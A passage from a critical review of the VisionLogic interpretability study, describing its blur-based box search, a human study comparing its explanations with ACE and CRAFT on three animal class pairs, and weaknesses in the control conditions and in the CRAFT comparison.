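4. Accept the boxes if the activation is now below the feature's threshold for the class. Otherwise, lower the 60% limit by five percentage points and try again, stopping at 10%.
5. If no boxes pass, repeat the search with Score-CAM, another heatmap method.

The blur makes this a causal test of what the feature responds to, an advantage over heatmaps alone. But the activation only has to fall below the threshold. With a threshold of 1, a 3% drop is enough for a feature at 1.02, while a feature at 5 must drop by more than 80%. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that blurring can also disturb a feature by making the picture unnatural.

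The study recruited 531 people, of whom 465 passed the checks. Each participant saw one pair of classes under one condition, studied 5, 10 and then 15 pictures, and took a test of seven new pictures after each session. The study compared VisionLogic with ACE, which groups similar pieces of pictures into concepts, and with *CRAFT* (2022), which finds concepts by breaking activations down into a few recurring patterns. All three methods used boxes.

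| Utility | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control maps | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Participants in total | 161 | 114 | 190 |

For huskies and wolves, VisionLogic raised average accuracy from about 68% to 85%, significantly better than all four alternatives. For otters and beavers, accuracy with VisionLogic was significantly higher than with ACE or CRAFT, but not significantly higher than with the control maps (p = 0.15) or no explanation (p = 0.16). Participants without explanations already averaged 89%, which left little room for improvement, and only 18 people saw VisionLogic's boxes. For the foxes, the differences between the five conditions were not significant (p = 0.058), and accuracy was slightly lower with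 VisionLogic than with no explanation.

The fox test was probably also a poor test of whether people can understand a model's failures. Participants without explanations averaged 86%, compared with 60% in the 2021 study, where half of the model's answers were wrong. In the newer study, participants may usually have been able to answer correctly just by recognising the animal.

Two details weaken the comparison with the control groups. First, the instructions told participants that seeing no explanation meant they were in the control group, which may have made those who saw none try less hard. Second, the method that Geng and colleagues cite for the control maps uses the model's gradients, and Colin and colleagues had tested it as a real explanation. If participants saw gradient maps, the study had no uninformative control.

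The comparison with CRAFT is even less certain. In CRAFT's original human study, CRAFT scored 1.53 on huskies and wolves and ACE scored 1.15. In the new study, they scored 0.89 and 1.01. Participants who saw CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted about 94% of the model's answers in the original study and about 61% in the new one. The pictures and participants differed, and putting CRAFT's concepts into boxes may have removed information that people need. The gap between the two CRAFT results is larger than VisionLogic's advantage over CRAFT, so the ranking of the methods is not settled. None of the explanations tested in these studies helped with the foxes.

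VisionLogic's result for huskies and wolves is good evidence that its explanations can help people predict what a biased model will do. It doesn't show that selecting features by contribution helped, because the three methods also differ in how they define concepts and find regions. To test that, researchers could use the same network and the same way of drawing boxes, but show one group the features most frequent for the class and another the features that contribute most to the margin. The test pictures would need to include cases where the two lists lead to different predictions, such as a van on a street, because otherwise participants could do well by learning a feature that the model ignores.
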